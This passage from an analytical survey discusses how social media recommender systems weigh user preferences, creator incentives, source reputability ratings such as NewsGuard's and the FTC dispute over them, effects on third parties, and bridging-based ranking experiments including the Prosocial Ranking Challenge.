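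Some of that evidence comes from creators' own accounts. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators believed that algorithms favoured provocative content and adjusted their work accordingly. Creators who believe this may turn to clickbait or conspiracy theories, and some ask viewers for replies to increase their comment counts. Their belief can change what they make even if it is wrong. A platform that stopped rewarding provocation might therefore have to convince creators of the change before their content improved.

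Other evidence suggests that audiences influence creators less than this account might imply. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, asked 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later how far they would support illegal or violent action for their views. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose support had risen sharply with those of 286 whose support had changed little. Channels that were especially popular with the first group used much angrier language. Over time, what channels produced mostly shaped what people watched, not the reverse, although for anger in the first group the influence ran both ways.

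This is a reason not to treat creators as simply giving audiences what they want. But the study did not change the ranking, so it can't show what those channels would have made under a different one. The two-way relationship for anger is also what we would expect from Clementson's argument, although that finding is based on a small group of viewers.

The same incentives can improve quality. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which a platform shows some viewers content that isn't worth their attention, because the larger audience gives creators a reason to make something better for the viewers who value it most. Suppose a film-maker will make a careful documentary for an audience of 1,000 but only a cheap one for an audience of 600. If 600 people gain 5 each from the careful version and 400 lose 1 each by seeing it, the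 net benefit is 2,600. If the platform shows the cheap version only to the 600, who gain 2 each, the benefit is 1,200. Showing the careful version to all 1,000 therefore does more good overall, but a feed that served each user separately would not show it to the 400 who lose by seeing it.

Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues note in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that many platforms keep learning from new reactions, so creators also have an incentive to consider how what they make today will affect the way the platform recommends their later work.

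Boutilier and colleagues think platforms should help creators choose what to make. A creator whose video fails can't easily tell whether nobody wanted it, it was badly made, or too many others had made something similar. The platform often can, and it could also tell creators which audiences lack good material. That advice could help users with rare tastes, but creators may also respond to it strategically. If two creators are splitting one audience, each may refuse to try something new in the hope that the other will. And if the platform asks how many viewers a creator needs in order to stay, the creator has a reason to exaggerate.

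### Recommendation as welfare economics

Researchers call a recommender "multistakeholder" when it takes account of several groups' interests. Milano and colleagues identify four such groups: users, the providers of items, the platform, and society. They argue that such a recommender acts as a "social planner" because it distributes rewards when it directs attention. They also argue that the approach rests on neoclassical welfare economics. It infers preferences from choices, treats satisfying them as a benefit, and has to balance one group's benefit against another's.

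Milano and colleagues consider several objections to this approach. One is that a user in the system's records may not correspond to one real person, as with the shared Netflix account. Another is that the answer depends on whether designers describe the problem at the level of individuals or of larger groups. Each shopper may prefer a cheap plastic product, for example, while the same shoppers, as a society, would prefer less waste. Milano and colleagues reply that a system designed only for users has both problems too. A family account still distorts its recommendations, and its designers still have to decide whether the user is a person or a household.

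The objection that nobody can list everyone a recommendation affects is harder to answer. Promoting a song, for example, may change how well a whole genre does. Milano and colleagues accept that this problem probably has no general solution. They recommend that designers state whose interests they are counting and why, and leave that choice open to challenge. This is reasonable, but people whose interests are left out may never learn that there is a choice to challenge.

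Another objection is that a platform has no common scale for comparing different groups' interests, such as an artist's exposure and a listener's enjoyment. Milano and colleagues answer that user-centred systems make the same comparisons, but less openly. Online shops, for example, often promote less popular products to help sell the whole catalogue, even when their own models rate other products as more relevant to the customer. Stating the trade-off openly doesn't supply a common scale, but it lets other people see how the company weighs these interests and object to its choice.

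The last objections concern preferences that are confused, misinformed or produced by the system itself. Milano and colleagues reply that these problems affect all recommenders, and that platforms should monitor and audit their recommenders and explain recommendations to users. This is a good answer to someone who would rather serve users alone, but a weaker one to critics such as Khosrowi and Beck, who doubt that satisfying inferred preferences is a good guide to welfare. Adding more groups whose preferences the system infers in the same way doesn't resolve that doubt. The analysis also deliberately considers only consequences. Summing benefits might favour exposing a few people's private data if enough others gained, and the sum would not include any objection based on those people's rights.

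Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*, explain how to evaluate a system from several groups' points of view. They add "upstream" groups, such as the songwriters behind a recording, "downstream" groups, such as the children whose teacher chooses a recommended book, and third parties, such as agencies that enforce laws against discrimination in hiring. Evaluators identify the groups, ask what each one values, choose measures for those values, and check with the groups that the measures are right. For a music service, they might track artists' royalties and inclusion in playlists, listeners' ratings and musical knowledge, the company's revenue, and ticket sales at concert venues.

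Evaluators can report the results side by side or combine them into one score. Burke and colleagues warn that an average can hide how a system treats subgroups. In the shared slot, the clip has a higher average endorsement than the hobby video (0.65 against 0.60), but Ana's score is 0.2 with the clip and 0.6 with the hobby video. Reporting scores by subgroup would reveal this but would not determine how much of the others' approval the platform should give up for her sake.

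Such evaluations are also hard to carry out, because standard research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except users. Burke and colleagues also cite research in which industry practitioners had little freedom to consult other groups, even when they thought it would help. Platforms are often reluctant to discuss these trade-offs publicly, and labels such as "Recommended for you" suggest that only the user's interests count. Spotify, a partial exception, says near the bottom of a page about its recommendations that it prioritises listeners' satisfaction but that commercial considerations, such as what content costs, may sometimes influence what it recommends.

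## Whether the reputability of a source should count

In the case of Ana and Ben, the political clip comes from an account with a source rating of 0.2, and the news report comes from an outlet with a rating of 0.9. These ratings are the same for every user, and a feed that ranks by engagement or endorsement doesn't use them. Whether a platform should use them depends partly on what they measure.

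Source reputability is a judgement about a publisher's or account's record, such as how often it has published false claims and whether it corrects them. A publisher with a good record can still get a story wrong. In 2004, the editors of The New York Times told readers that some of the paper's reporting on Iraqi weapons had not been rigorous enough. A stranger with no record can also post an accurate video of a collapsing bridge before any newspaper arrives.

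Having a good record is also different from agreeing with officials. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that Covid-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An outlet that reported the dissenting scientists' evidence at the time was closer to the truth than the organization was. Popularity is an even weaker sign of accuracy, because an account can win a large audience by being funny or telling its followers what they already think.

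### The argument for counting it

The case for giving reputability some weight runs as follows:

1. Users often can't check an item for themselves.
2. A source's record is evidence of whether its next item is accurate.
3. Users want true beliefs, or owe other people some care about what is true.
4. Therefore, a recommender system has a reason to favour items from sources with good records.

The first premise is true of most news. A reader in Leeds can't find out alone whether a minister in Jakarta took a bribe. The premise is less true of a video about tying a knot, which the viewer can test with a piece of rope, and it hardly applies to songs or jokes.

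The second premise needs some arithmetic, because an outlet's record is only a starting point. Suppose 95% of one outlet's items are accurate and 60% of another's. Someone who knows nothing else about an item should use those figures. Now suppose a fact-checker who is right 90% of the time checks one item from each outlet and finds the weaker outlet's item accurate and the stronger outlet's item false. Each verdict shifts the odds by a factor of nine. The probability that the weaker outlet's item is accurate rises from 60% to about 93% (from odds of 1.5 to 1 to 13.5 to 1), and the probability for the stronger outlet's item falls from 95% to about 68% (from 19 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1). A platform that has a good check on an item should therefore trust the check more than the record. But nobody checks most posts, and the checked ones have often spread widely by then, whereas the platform knows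 the outlet's record from the moment of posting.

The third premise contains two different reasons to show Ana reliable news. If she wants true beliefs, reliable news serves her own aims. If she owes other people some care about the truth, perhaps because she votes or has a child to vaccinate, the platform has a reason to show her reliable news even when she doesn't want it. Sometimes neither reason applies. Someone reading celebrity gossip may not care whether it is true, and little depends on it.

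The conclusion gives the platform a reason to favour reputable sources, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give reputability relative to what a user enjoys.

### Ben, who knows the source is poor

A platform might use source ratings only to predict what users would endorse. This can work for a new user. The young Americans studied by Kim and colleagues gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources when describing their ideal feeds, so a high rating is some evidence of approval. But suppose Ben knows that the account behind the clip has a bad record and prefers the clip anyway. The rating adds no evidence in his case, because we have assumed that the platform already correctly predicts a 0.8 chance that he will approve of the clip. Lowering that figure because of the source would make the prediction wrong.

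Anyone who still wants to lower the clip in Ben's feed has to treat reputability as valuable in itself or as a sign of something else that matters, such as his welfare or other people's. Suppose the platform multiplies the source rating by a weight and adds the result to Ben's endorsement. The hobby video overtakes the clip only once the weight reaches about 0.67, meaning that the rating counts about two-thirds as much as Ben's endorsement.

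The strength of the case for doing so depends on why Ben likes the clip. He may enjoy being on a side without believing every word, like a football fan joining in a chant, and then the clip's unreliability does him little harm. But he may think the account is accurate and the raters are prejudiced. In that case he does want true beliefs, and he and the raters disagree about a fact. One of them is wrong, and his approval of the clip can't settle which.

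### How people measure it

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate news sources and sells the ratings to readers, advertisers and technology companies. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the US government, the company has rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites. Analysts score each site out of 100, using nine criteria with different weights. They ask, for example, whether the site repeatedly publishes provably false information, corrects its errors, and discloses who owns and finances it. Publishers can respond before a rating appears, and senior staff check each rating.

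NewsGuard's published weights are 22 points for avoiding repeated falsehoods, 18 for gathering information responsibly, and 7.5 each for disclosing ownership and labelling advertising. A site that failed only on repeated falsehoods would therefore score 78. This does not mean that 78% of its articles are accurate, and a platform that treated the score as a probability would be misusing it. NewsGuard also reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. This is a benefit if the changes make the news more accurate, but adding a page about ownership is much easier than improving the reporting.

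Expert ratings may depend on which experts a platform asks. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and finds that they generally correlate highly. No set covered every site, so the paper estimates the missing ratings from the pattern of the existing ones. It then gives each of 11,520 sites a single score using principal component analysis, which weights the sets to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. The result shows that choosing a different set of experts would usually make little difference to the order of the sites. It can't show that the experts are right, because people with similar training can make the same mistakes.

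A platform could instead ask the public which sources they trust. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) surveyed 1,010 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and 970 from another survey service. They asked how familiar people were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. The sources were mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites, and websites that published blatantly false stories. Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both groups trusted them far more than the other websites. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

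Pennycook and Rand also found that the public's ratings became much less useful when they excluded ratings from people who didn't know a source. People tend to distrust names they have never heard of, and most had never heard of the websites that made up stories. For the same reason, they would tend to rate a careful new outlet poorly.

People might also answer dishonestly if they knew that their answers would change what others see. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* (2020) with 984 Americans, telling half of them that their answers would inform social media rankings. This made their ratings more politically polarised, but the ratings still matched fact-checkers' judgements about as well as the other half's did. But an anonymous survey of people chosen by researchers is a fairly weak test. A party or publisher that organised its supporters to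 answer might distort the ratings more.

Automated signals cost less and cover more sites. Google's original PageRank method gave a web page a higher score when high-scoring pages linked to it. In 2019 Facebook introduced Click-Gap, a signal that looked for websites that got far more of their visitors from Facebook than their standing on the rest of the web would suggest. Both signals measure how other websites treat a source, so they come close to measuring popularity among established sites. Language models can also rate outlets. *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) found a correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and human experts' ratings, but the model tested is now several generations old.

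### Whether reactions already favour good sources

If people reacted more to reliable news, a feed that ranked by engagement would promote it without any source ratings. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) tested whether people do react more to reliable news on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, and rated each site's quality from 0 to 1 using the scores from Lin and colleagues. Rounded to the nearest 0.25, InfoWars scored 0, Breitbart 0.25, Fox News 0.5, The New York Times 0.75, and the BBC and Reuters 1.

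People with many followers get more likes whatever they post, so the researchers compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reposts on average than the same user's links to higher-quality ones. Links to the lowest-scoring sites got about 7% more than links to the highest-scoring ones, so if someone's links to Reuters average 100 likes and reposts, their links to InfoWars would average about 107.

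Algorithms can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users may prefer material that is novel, negative or moralising. But the difference seemed to come more from weak reactions to a few famous good sites, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Reuters, than from the success of bad ones. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for paywalls.

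High-quality news was still much more common than low-quality news and got far more engagement in total. The study also used the publisher's rating as a stand-in for accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the particular articles that did well were false. It did not cover Facebook, YouTube or TikTok.

These results mean that a platform can't rely on engagement to favour reliable sources, and that ranking by engagement will probably put them at a slight disadvantage. Removing a 7% disadvantage would take a far smaller weight than the one that moves the clip out of first place for Ben. Defenders of source ratings sometimes argue for the small correction and then propose the large one, which needs a separate argument.

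### What platforms have done

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would prioritise news from sources its users trusted. Its survey asked people whether they recognised a website and how much they trusted it. Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook wanted to favour outlets trusted even by people who don't read them over those trusted only by their own readers. After the US election in November 2020, The New York Times reported that Facebook had temporarily increased the weight of its internal "news ecosystem quality" scores, which made outlets such as CNN and NPR more prominent and partisan sites less so.

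Facebook also kept its own records of which sources shared false claims. When outside fact-checkers found that a page or website had done so repeatedly, Facebook showed all of that source's posts to fewer people, not only the false ones. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that it was ending the fact-checking programme in the United States and replacing it with notes written by users, which add context to particular posts but don't rate the publisher.

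YouTube has relied on people who assess videos using written guidelines. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there, explained that they consider the reputation of the speaker and the channel, among other things. Software trained on their assessments scores other videos, and YouTube promotes higher-scoring news and information videos more widely. For music and entertainment, it largely leaves the choice to viewers' tastes. This division fits the argument for reputability well, since the argument is weakest when viewers aren't trying to learn anything.

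X has gone furthest in the other direction, and its description of its 2026 feed mentions no rating of publishers. Publisher ratings also have a new use outside feeds. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard has offered its data to AI companies since February 2023 to help them train chatbots to avoid misinformation.

### New outlets and old ones

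An old objection to ranking by reputation is that it rewards those who already have one. This can happen even if the raters are fair. Suppose a platform expects 70% of a typical outlet's items to be accurate, and gives that expectation as much weight as 20 checked items. If a new outlet has had ten items checked and all were accurate, its estimated accuracy is (14 + 10)/(20 + 10), or 80%. An established outlet with 950 accurate items out of 1,000 gets (14 + 950)/(20 + 1,000), or about 95%. The new outlet ranks lower despite its perfect record because only ten of its items have been checked.

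A platform is right to be less sure of a new outlet, but the resulting low rank becomes unfair if it means that few people see the outlet's work and nobody checks more of it. The platform can reduce this unfairness by checking a sample of items from new outlets and showing those items to some users while it learns how reliable the outlets are. It can also avoid signals such as name recognition, which measure age and fame as much as reliability. Criteria like NewsGuard's are better because even a site with three staff can name its owners and correct its mistakes. But small outlets have less time to deal with raters, and a local blogger may never hear that a rating exists.

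### Political skew

Conservative critics say expert ratings are biased against their side. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, claims that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium says NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

A gap between the averages doesn't show bias on its own, because a fair rater would also find a gap if the outlets on one side published more false stories. NewsGuard's defence is also inconclusive. The company points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, that the conservative Washington Examiner scores higher than the liberal Daily Beast, and that groups on the left and right have both accused it of bias. But a few well-chosen pairs can't show that the ratings are fair overall, and both sides would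 probably complain about a rater who was biased against only one of them.

A better test compares the experts' ratings with those of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Because the two sets of ratings are very similar, Mosleh and colleagues argue that bias is unlikely to explain the lower ratings of right-leaning outlets. But the ratings could be highly correlated even if the experts were somewhat biased. Suppose a balanced group gives four left-leaning outlets 40, 60, 80 and 90, and four right-leaning ones 20, 40, 60 and 80. If experts give the left-leaning outlets the same ratings but rate each right-leaning outlet ten points lower, the correlation is still 0.98.

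*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), by Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that conservative users shared far more links to low-quality sites, even when only Republicans judged which sites were low-quality. Expert bias therefore can't explain the whole difference, though it could add to it. A cautious platform could use ratings from a politically balanced public, which would probably rank the outlets in nearly the same order and would be easier to defend.

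Even a fair rating would have unequal effects. If right-leaning outlets have worse records on average, ranking by record will show people fewer of them, and some readers will lose outlets that share their outlook on tax or religion, where fact-checkers can't say who is right. A platform could reduce this loss by promoting the most reliable outlets of each political leaning. Ben would then see a more reliable source that shares his politics instead of one from the other side.

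### Authorities that turn out to be wrong

From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped when scientists and the US government began to treat the virus's origin as an open question. Facebook judged these posts by whether they contradicted expert opinion at the time, not by who posted them, though critics of source ratings often cite such cases. Someone can support ranking by a publisher's record and still oppose removing claims that officials reject.

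The objection still applies to records when reputable sources make the same mistake. An outlet that is right 95% of the time publishes 50 false items in every thousand. If outlets make different errors, readers can find the truth in another reputable outlet. But if all the reputable outlets rely on the same official, they will all be wrong when the official is, and the ranking will push down the few accounts that were right, no matter how many equally rated sources are added.

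Dissenters are sometimes right, which is a reason to limit the weight of reputability, particularly when the evidence is new and the experts are still arguing. It is also a reason not to require a minimum rating before an item can appear at all. Without that minimum, a low-ranked post by a dissenting doctor can still rise if enough readers value it. A poor record still shouldn't count in a source's favor, because most claims from unreliable sources that contradict the experts are false.

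### Epistemic paternalism

Lowering Ben's clip for the sake of his beliefs is epistemic paternalism, meaning paternalism that aims to give people truer beliefs. Alvin Goldman named the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). He began with a principle that sounds hard to deny: if the aim is truth, someone who controls what evidence another person sees should pass on everything relevant that they can share with little effort or expense.

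Goldman thought courts give good reason to reject this principle. A judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury even though they are relevant, because jurors are likely to make too much of them. Hiding some evidence can therefore lead people to the truth more often than showing them all of it. But he thought that whether hiding evidence is acceptable depends partly on who controls the information, how they select it, and whether people can get it elsewhere.

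A feed looks worse than a court by these standards. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can challenge a judge's decision, and a higher court can overturn it. Ben may not even know that the platform has ranked the clip lower. A court also has a stronger reason than a platform to control what people hear, because jurors are deciding another person's fate and Ben is only deciding what he thinks. But Ben can still search for the account or follow it, while a juror who looked up the defendant's record would be breaking the law.

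Defenders also reply that a feed has to leave out nearly everything, so Ben's evidence is already a selection. This is true, so the platform can't avoid influencing what he believes. But a shop that can't stock every book may still choose its books by what customers ask for, and Ben could ask the platform to do the same.

A label is less intrusive because it informs users about the source without changing the ranking, but labels may not do much. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, encouraged a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts an icon beside links in feeds and search results. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After three weeks they could not detect any average change in how much low-quality news people read,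 though the heaviest readers of it may have cut down. Labels would be even less useful to Ben, because he already knows what the icon would show.

Goldman's defence also works only if the interference improves people's beliefs, and a platform would need to show that it does. Researchers can test this by adding reputable news to feeds. The objection no longer applies if Ana asks the platform to favour reliable sources because she can't check them all herself. She is then delegating a job, much as she would by subscribing to a newspaper.

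### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the dispute over ratings has reached the courts through advertising. Advertisers buy space on thousands of websites at once through automated systems, and many use ratings like NewsGuard's to keep their ads away from false stories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, suspects that advertising agencies used such ratings to organise boycotts. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman two months later, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

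On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods, customers and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to withdraw the demand. In February it sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for opinions that the First Amendment protects.

Ferguson rejected the request in March in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the demand was one of seventeen still outstanding in a wide investigation, that other recipients had not published ratings like NewsGuard's, and that NewsGuard had not shown that the demand had changed anything it published. The investigation concerned whether competitors had agreed to withhold advertising. Competition law allows an advertiser to avoid any website it likes, but it forbids rivals from agreeing to boycott one. If the agencies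 did agree to a boycott, the accuracy of the ratings would be no defence.

NewsGuard has a stronger complaint about the remedies. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) approved a final order on the advertising group Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a rival, Interpublic. The order stops Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asks it to. NewsGuard objects that the order also covers judgements about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", and so in effect blacklists NewsGuard.

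In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of agreeing on a common "Brand Safety Floor" to exclude misinformation. The agencies accepted similar orders, which a federal court approved. MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety Under Guise Of Fighting 'Censorship'* reports that the orders forbid them to direct ad spending according to journalistic standards set by a third party. Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, later settled on similar terms, according to the FTC. Because the agencies settled, no trial has tested whether they colluded.

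These orders go further than the alleged offence required. A ban on agreements between rivals would have left each agency free to buy NewsGuard's ratings and use them for all its clients. Under the orders, an agency can use them only for a client that asks. This doesn't ban the ratings, but it makes them harder to sell.

The FTC dropped its demand for records on 16 April 2026, saying that the new settlement had resolved the matter. According to The Washington Times (2026), the FTC argued that the settlement proved it had not been retaliating, while NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said the company had no contracts with those agencies. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. That finding does not settle whether the FTC retaliated, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker notes that NewsGuard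 can ask again for the actions to be blocked.

NewsGuard appealed instead. In June it told the appeals court that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). By early October a panel of judges had questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December. Media Matters, a liberal press-monitoring group, had more success with a similar challenge. Mondaq reports that a judge halted the FTC's demand for the group's records, and that the FTC settled in May 2026 by withdrawing the demand and promising not to issue a comparable one.

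The orders bind advertising agencies, not recommender systems, so a platform can still buy NewsGuard's ratings and rank by them. But the orders can affect feeds indirectly, because advertising pays for much of the news that platforms recommend, and an outlet with a poor rating can now expect to lose less advertising.

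## Whether effects on other people should count

If a feed recommends a false story about vaccines and a parent believes it, other people's children may be put at risk of measles. An effect of a recommendation on people other than the user who receives it is called an external effect. In the example of Ana and Ben, the political clip has the lowest score for its effects on others. Ben would probably approve of seeing it, so if only Ben counts, there is no reason to rank it lower.

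A recommendation can change how its recipient treats other people, whose interests also matter. Neither Ben's clicks nor his approval reliably reflects those interests, so a recommendation can please him and still be bad overall. His approval may include some concern for others, since a considerate person can regret enjoying something that hurts somebody, but he may not know or care how the clip affects other people. This gives a platform a reason to consider effects on other people, but it doesn't show how large those effects are or how much they should count against what Ben wants.

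### Victims, shared goods and other people's tastes

Suppose a video falsely accuses a named teacher of abusing pupils, and some viewers send the teacher threats. The teacher has a serious complaint against whoever spread the video, no matter how many viewers enjoyed it. Harms like this are the easiest to recognise because they have an identifiable victim, and defamation law already covers some of them.

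Damage to a shared good, such as civil politics, is harder to see because it is spread over many people. Suppose that watching an angry clip is worth 10p to the viewer but makes local politics slightly nastier, which costs each of the town's 2,000 residents a hundredth of a penny. Nobody would notice a loss that small, but together the residents lose 20p, twice what the viewer gains. If every resident watches one clip a day, each gains 10p a day and loses 20p. Yet no resident has a selfish reason to stop, because skipping a clip would lose them 10p and save them only a hundredth of a penny. A feed that served each resident's interests separately would therefore keep showing the clips, leaving all of them worse off.

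This kind of damage is also hard to trace to particular recommendations. Luke Thorburn and Aviv Ovadya, who study how ranking affects social conflict, compared it to climate change in an article for Nieman Lab. Scientists can rarely say how much social media contributed to a particular riot, but feeds that favour inflammatory posts may make violence more likely, much as warming makes extreme weather more likely.

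Some people dislike what others watch. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows that when such preferences count, letting people choose for themselves can produce a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative. In Sen's example, there is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for obscenity, and two men called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides only about his own reading, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

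The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that such preferences shouldn't count, because they let some people's opinions about how others should live reduce what those others get. If a feed counted these preferences, a hundred neighbours who disapprove of gay romances could outvote the one man who wants to watch them. People can also present a dislike as concern for a shared good. Ana may say that the clip damages politics when she only dislikes Ben's side. One test is whether she can name an effect on other people besides their displeasure at knowing he watches it.

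### Bridging and how to compute it

Most experiments on external effects concern affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the other political party. Researchers have tried to reduce it through bridging, which means favouring items that people from opposing groups both value, or that express qualities thought to ease conflict between them. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say the aim is to increase understanding and trust across divides without requiring people to agree, and they describe several ways to compute how bridging an item is.

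A platform can look for approval from people who normally disagree, or check whether many people love an item while many others hate it. It could also show people more posts from sources they don't usually see, but Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that this works, because some research suggests that indiscriminate exposure to the other side makes relations worse. A more direct method is to ask people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", and link their answers to what they have recently seen. Software can also scan the posts themselves for contempt or compassion.

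X uses approval across viewpoints for Community Notes, which are short notes that users write to add context to misleading posts. Other users rate whether a note is helpful. The method is a form of matrix factorisation, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula:

**predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)**

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is apart from anyone's viewpoint. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is large when the two viewpoints match. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that nobody has to label users as liberal or conservative, because the method learns whichever viewpoints best explain how people rate notes.

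Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the two sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1. Ninety raters with viewpoint 1 call a note helpful, and ten with viewpoint −1 don't. The formula fits every vote if i(note) is 0 and f(note) is 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0. If both sides call another note helpful, the formula fits when i(note) is 0.5 and f(note) is 0. A note needs an i(note) of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, so the second note passes and the first fails, although 90% of its raters called it helpful. The real system also penalises large values of i more heavily than large values of f, so it attributes votes to viewpoint where possible. Few notes appeal to both sides. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes an early version of the feature, reports that most notes were highly polarised.

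A feed can apply the same idea by scoring each item on its approval in the group that likes it less. This is the maxmin rule again. If Ana and Ben stand for opposed groups, the hobby video wins. But they now have separate feeds, so Ben loses a clip he approves of because people like Ana dislike it. The hobby video also doesn't help the two sides understand each other. Ovadya and Thorburn give cat memes as an example of the shallow content such a score could reward.

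Some evidence suggests that this problem is real. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version improved the quality of the sites at the top of the ranking but pushed down links about controversial topics. The researchers suggest taking the topic into account, for instance by comparing articles about abortion with each other instead of with recipes.

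### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on real feeds, three chosen from a competition for researchers and two they added themselves. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the US presidential election, from September 2024 to February 2025. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent the top posts in their feeds to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. A control group kept each platform's own ranking, and everyone else received one of the alternatives on all three platforms.

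The table shows how each alternative changed polarisation and users' reported experience, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
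| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about liberals and conservatives | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
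| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The polarisation measure combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On average, participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other one, and the alternatives narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. The thermometer result alone is less certain than the combined one and is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

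Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though either change on its own could be due to chance. People who want the parties to get along might welcome only the added warmth towards the other party.

The effects on time spent were mixed. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 0.32 more on X (about 11%). The exception on X was Diverse Approval, which cut use by half a minute. Average daily use was only about 5.5 minutes on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X, because the extension measured active use on computers and not on phones. Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarisation doesn't have to reduce engagement. Their results support this for X, but Facebook would probably consider a 7% fall a serious loss.

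To measure experience, the researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was "bad for the world". The experiences people reported became slightly worse overall, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how far the other side supports it.

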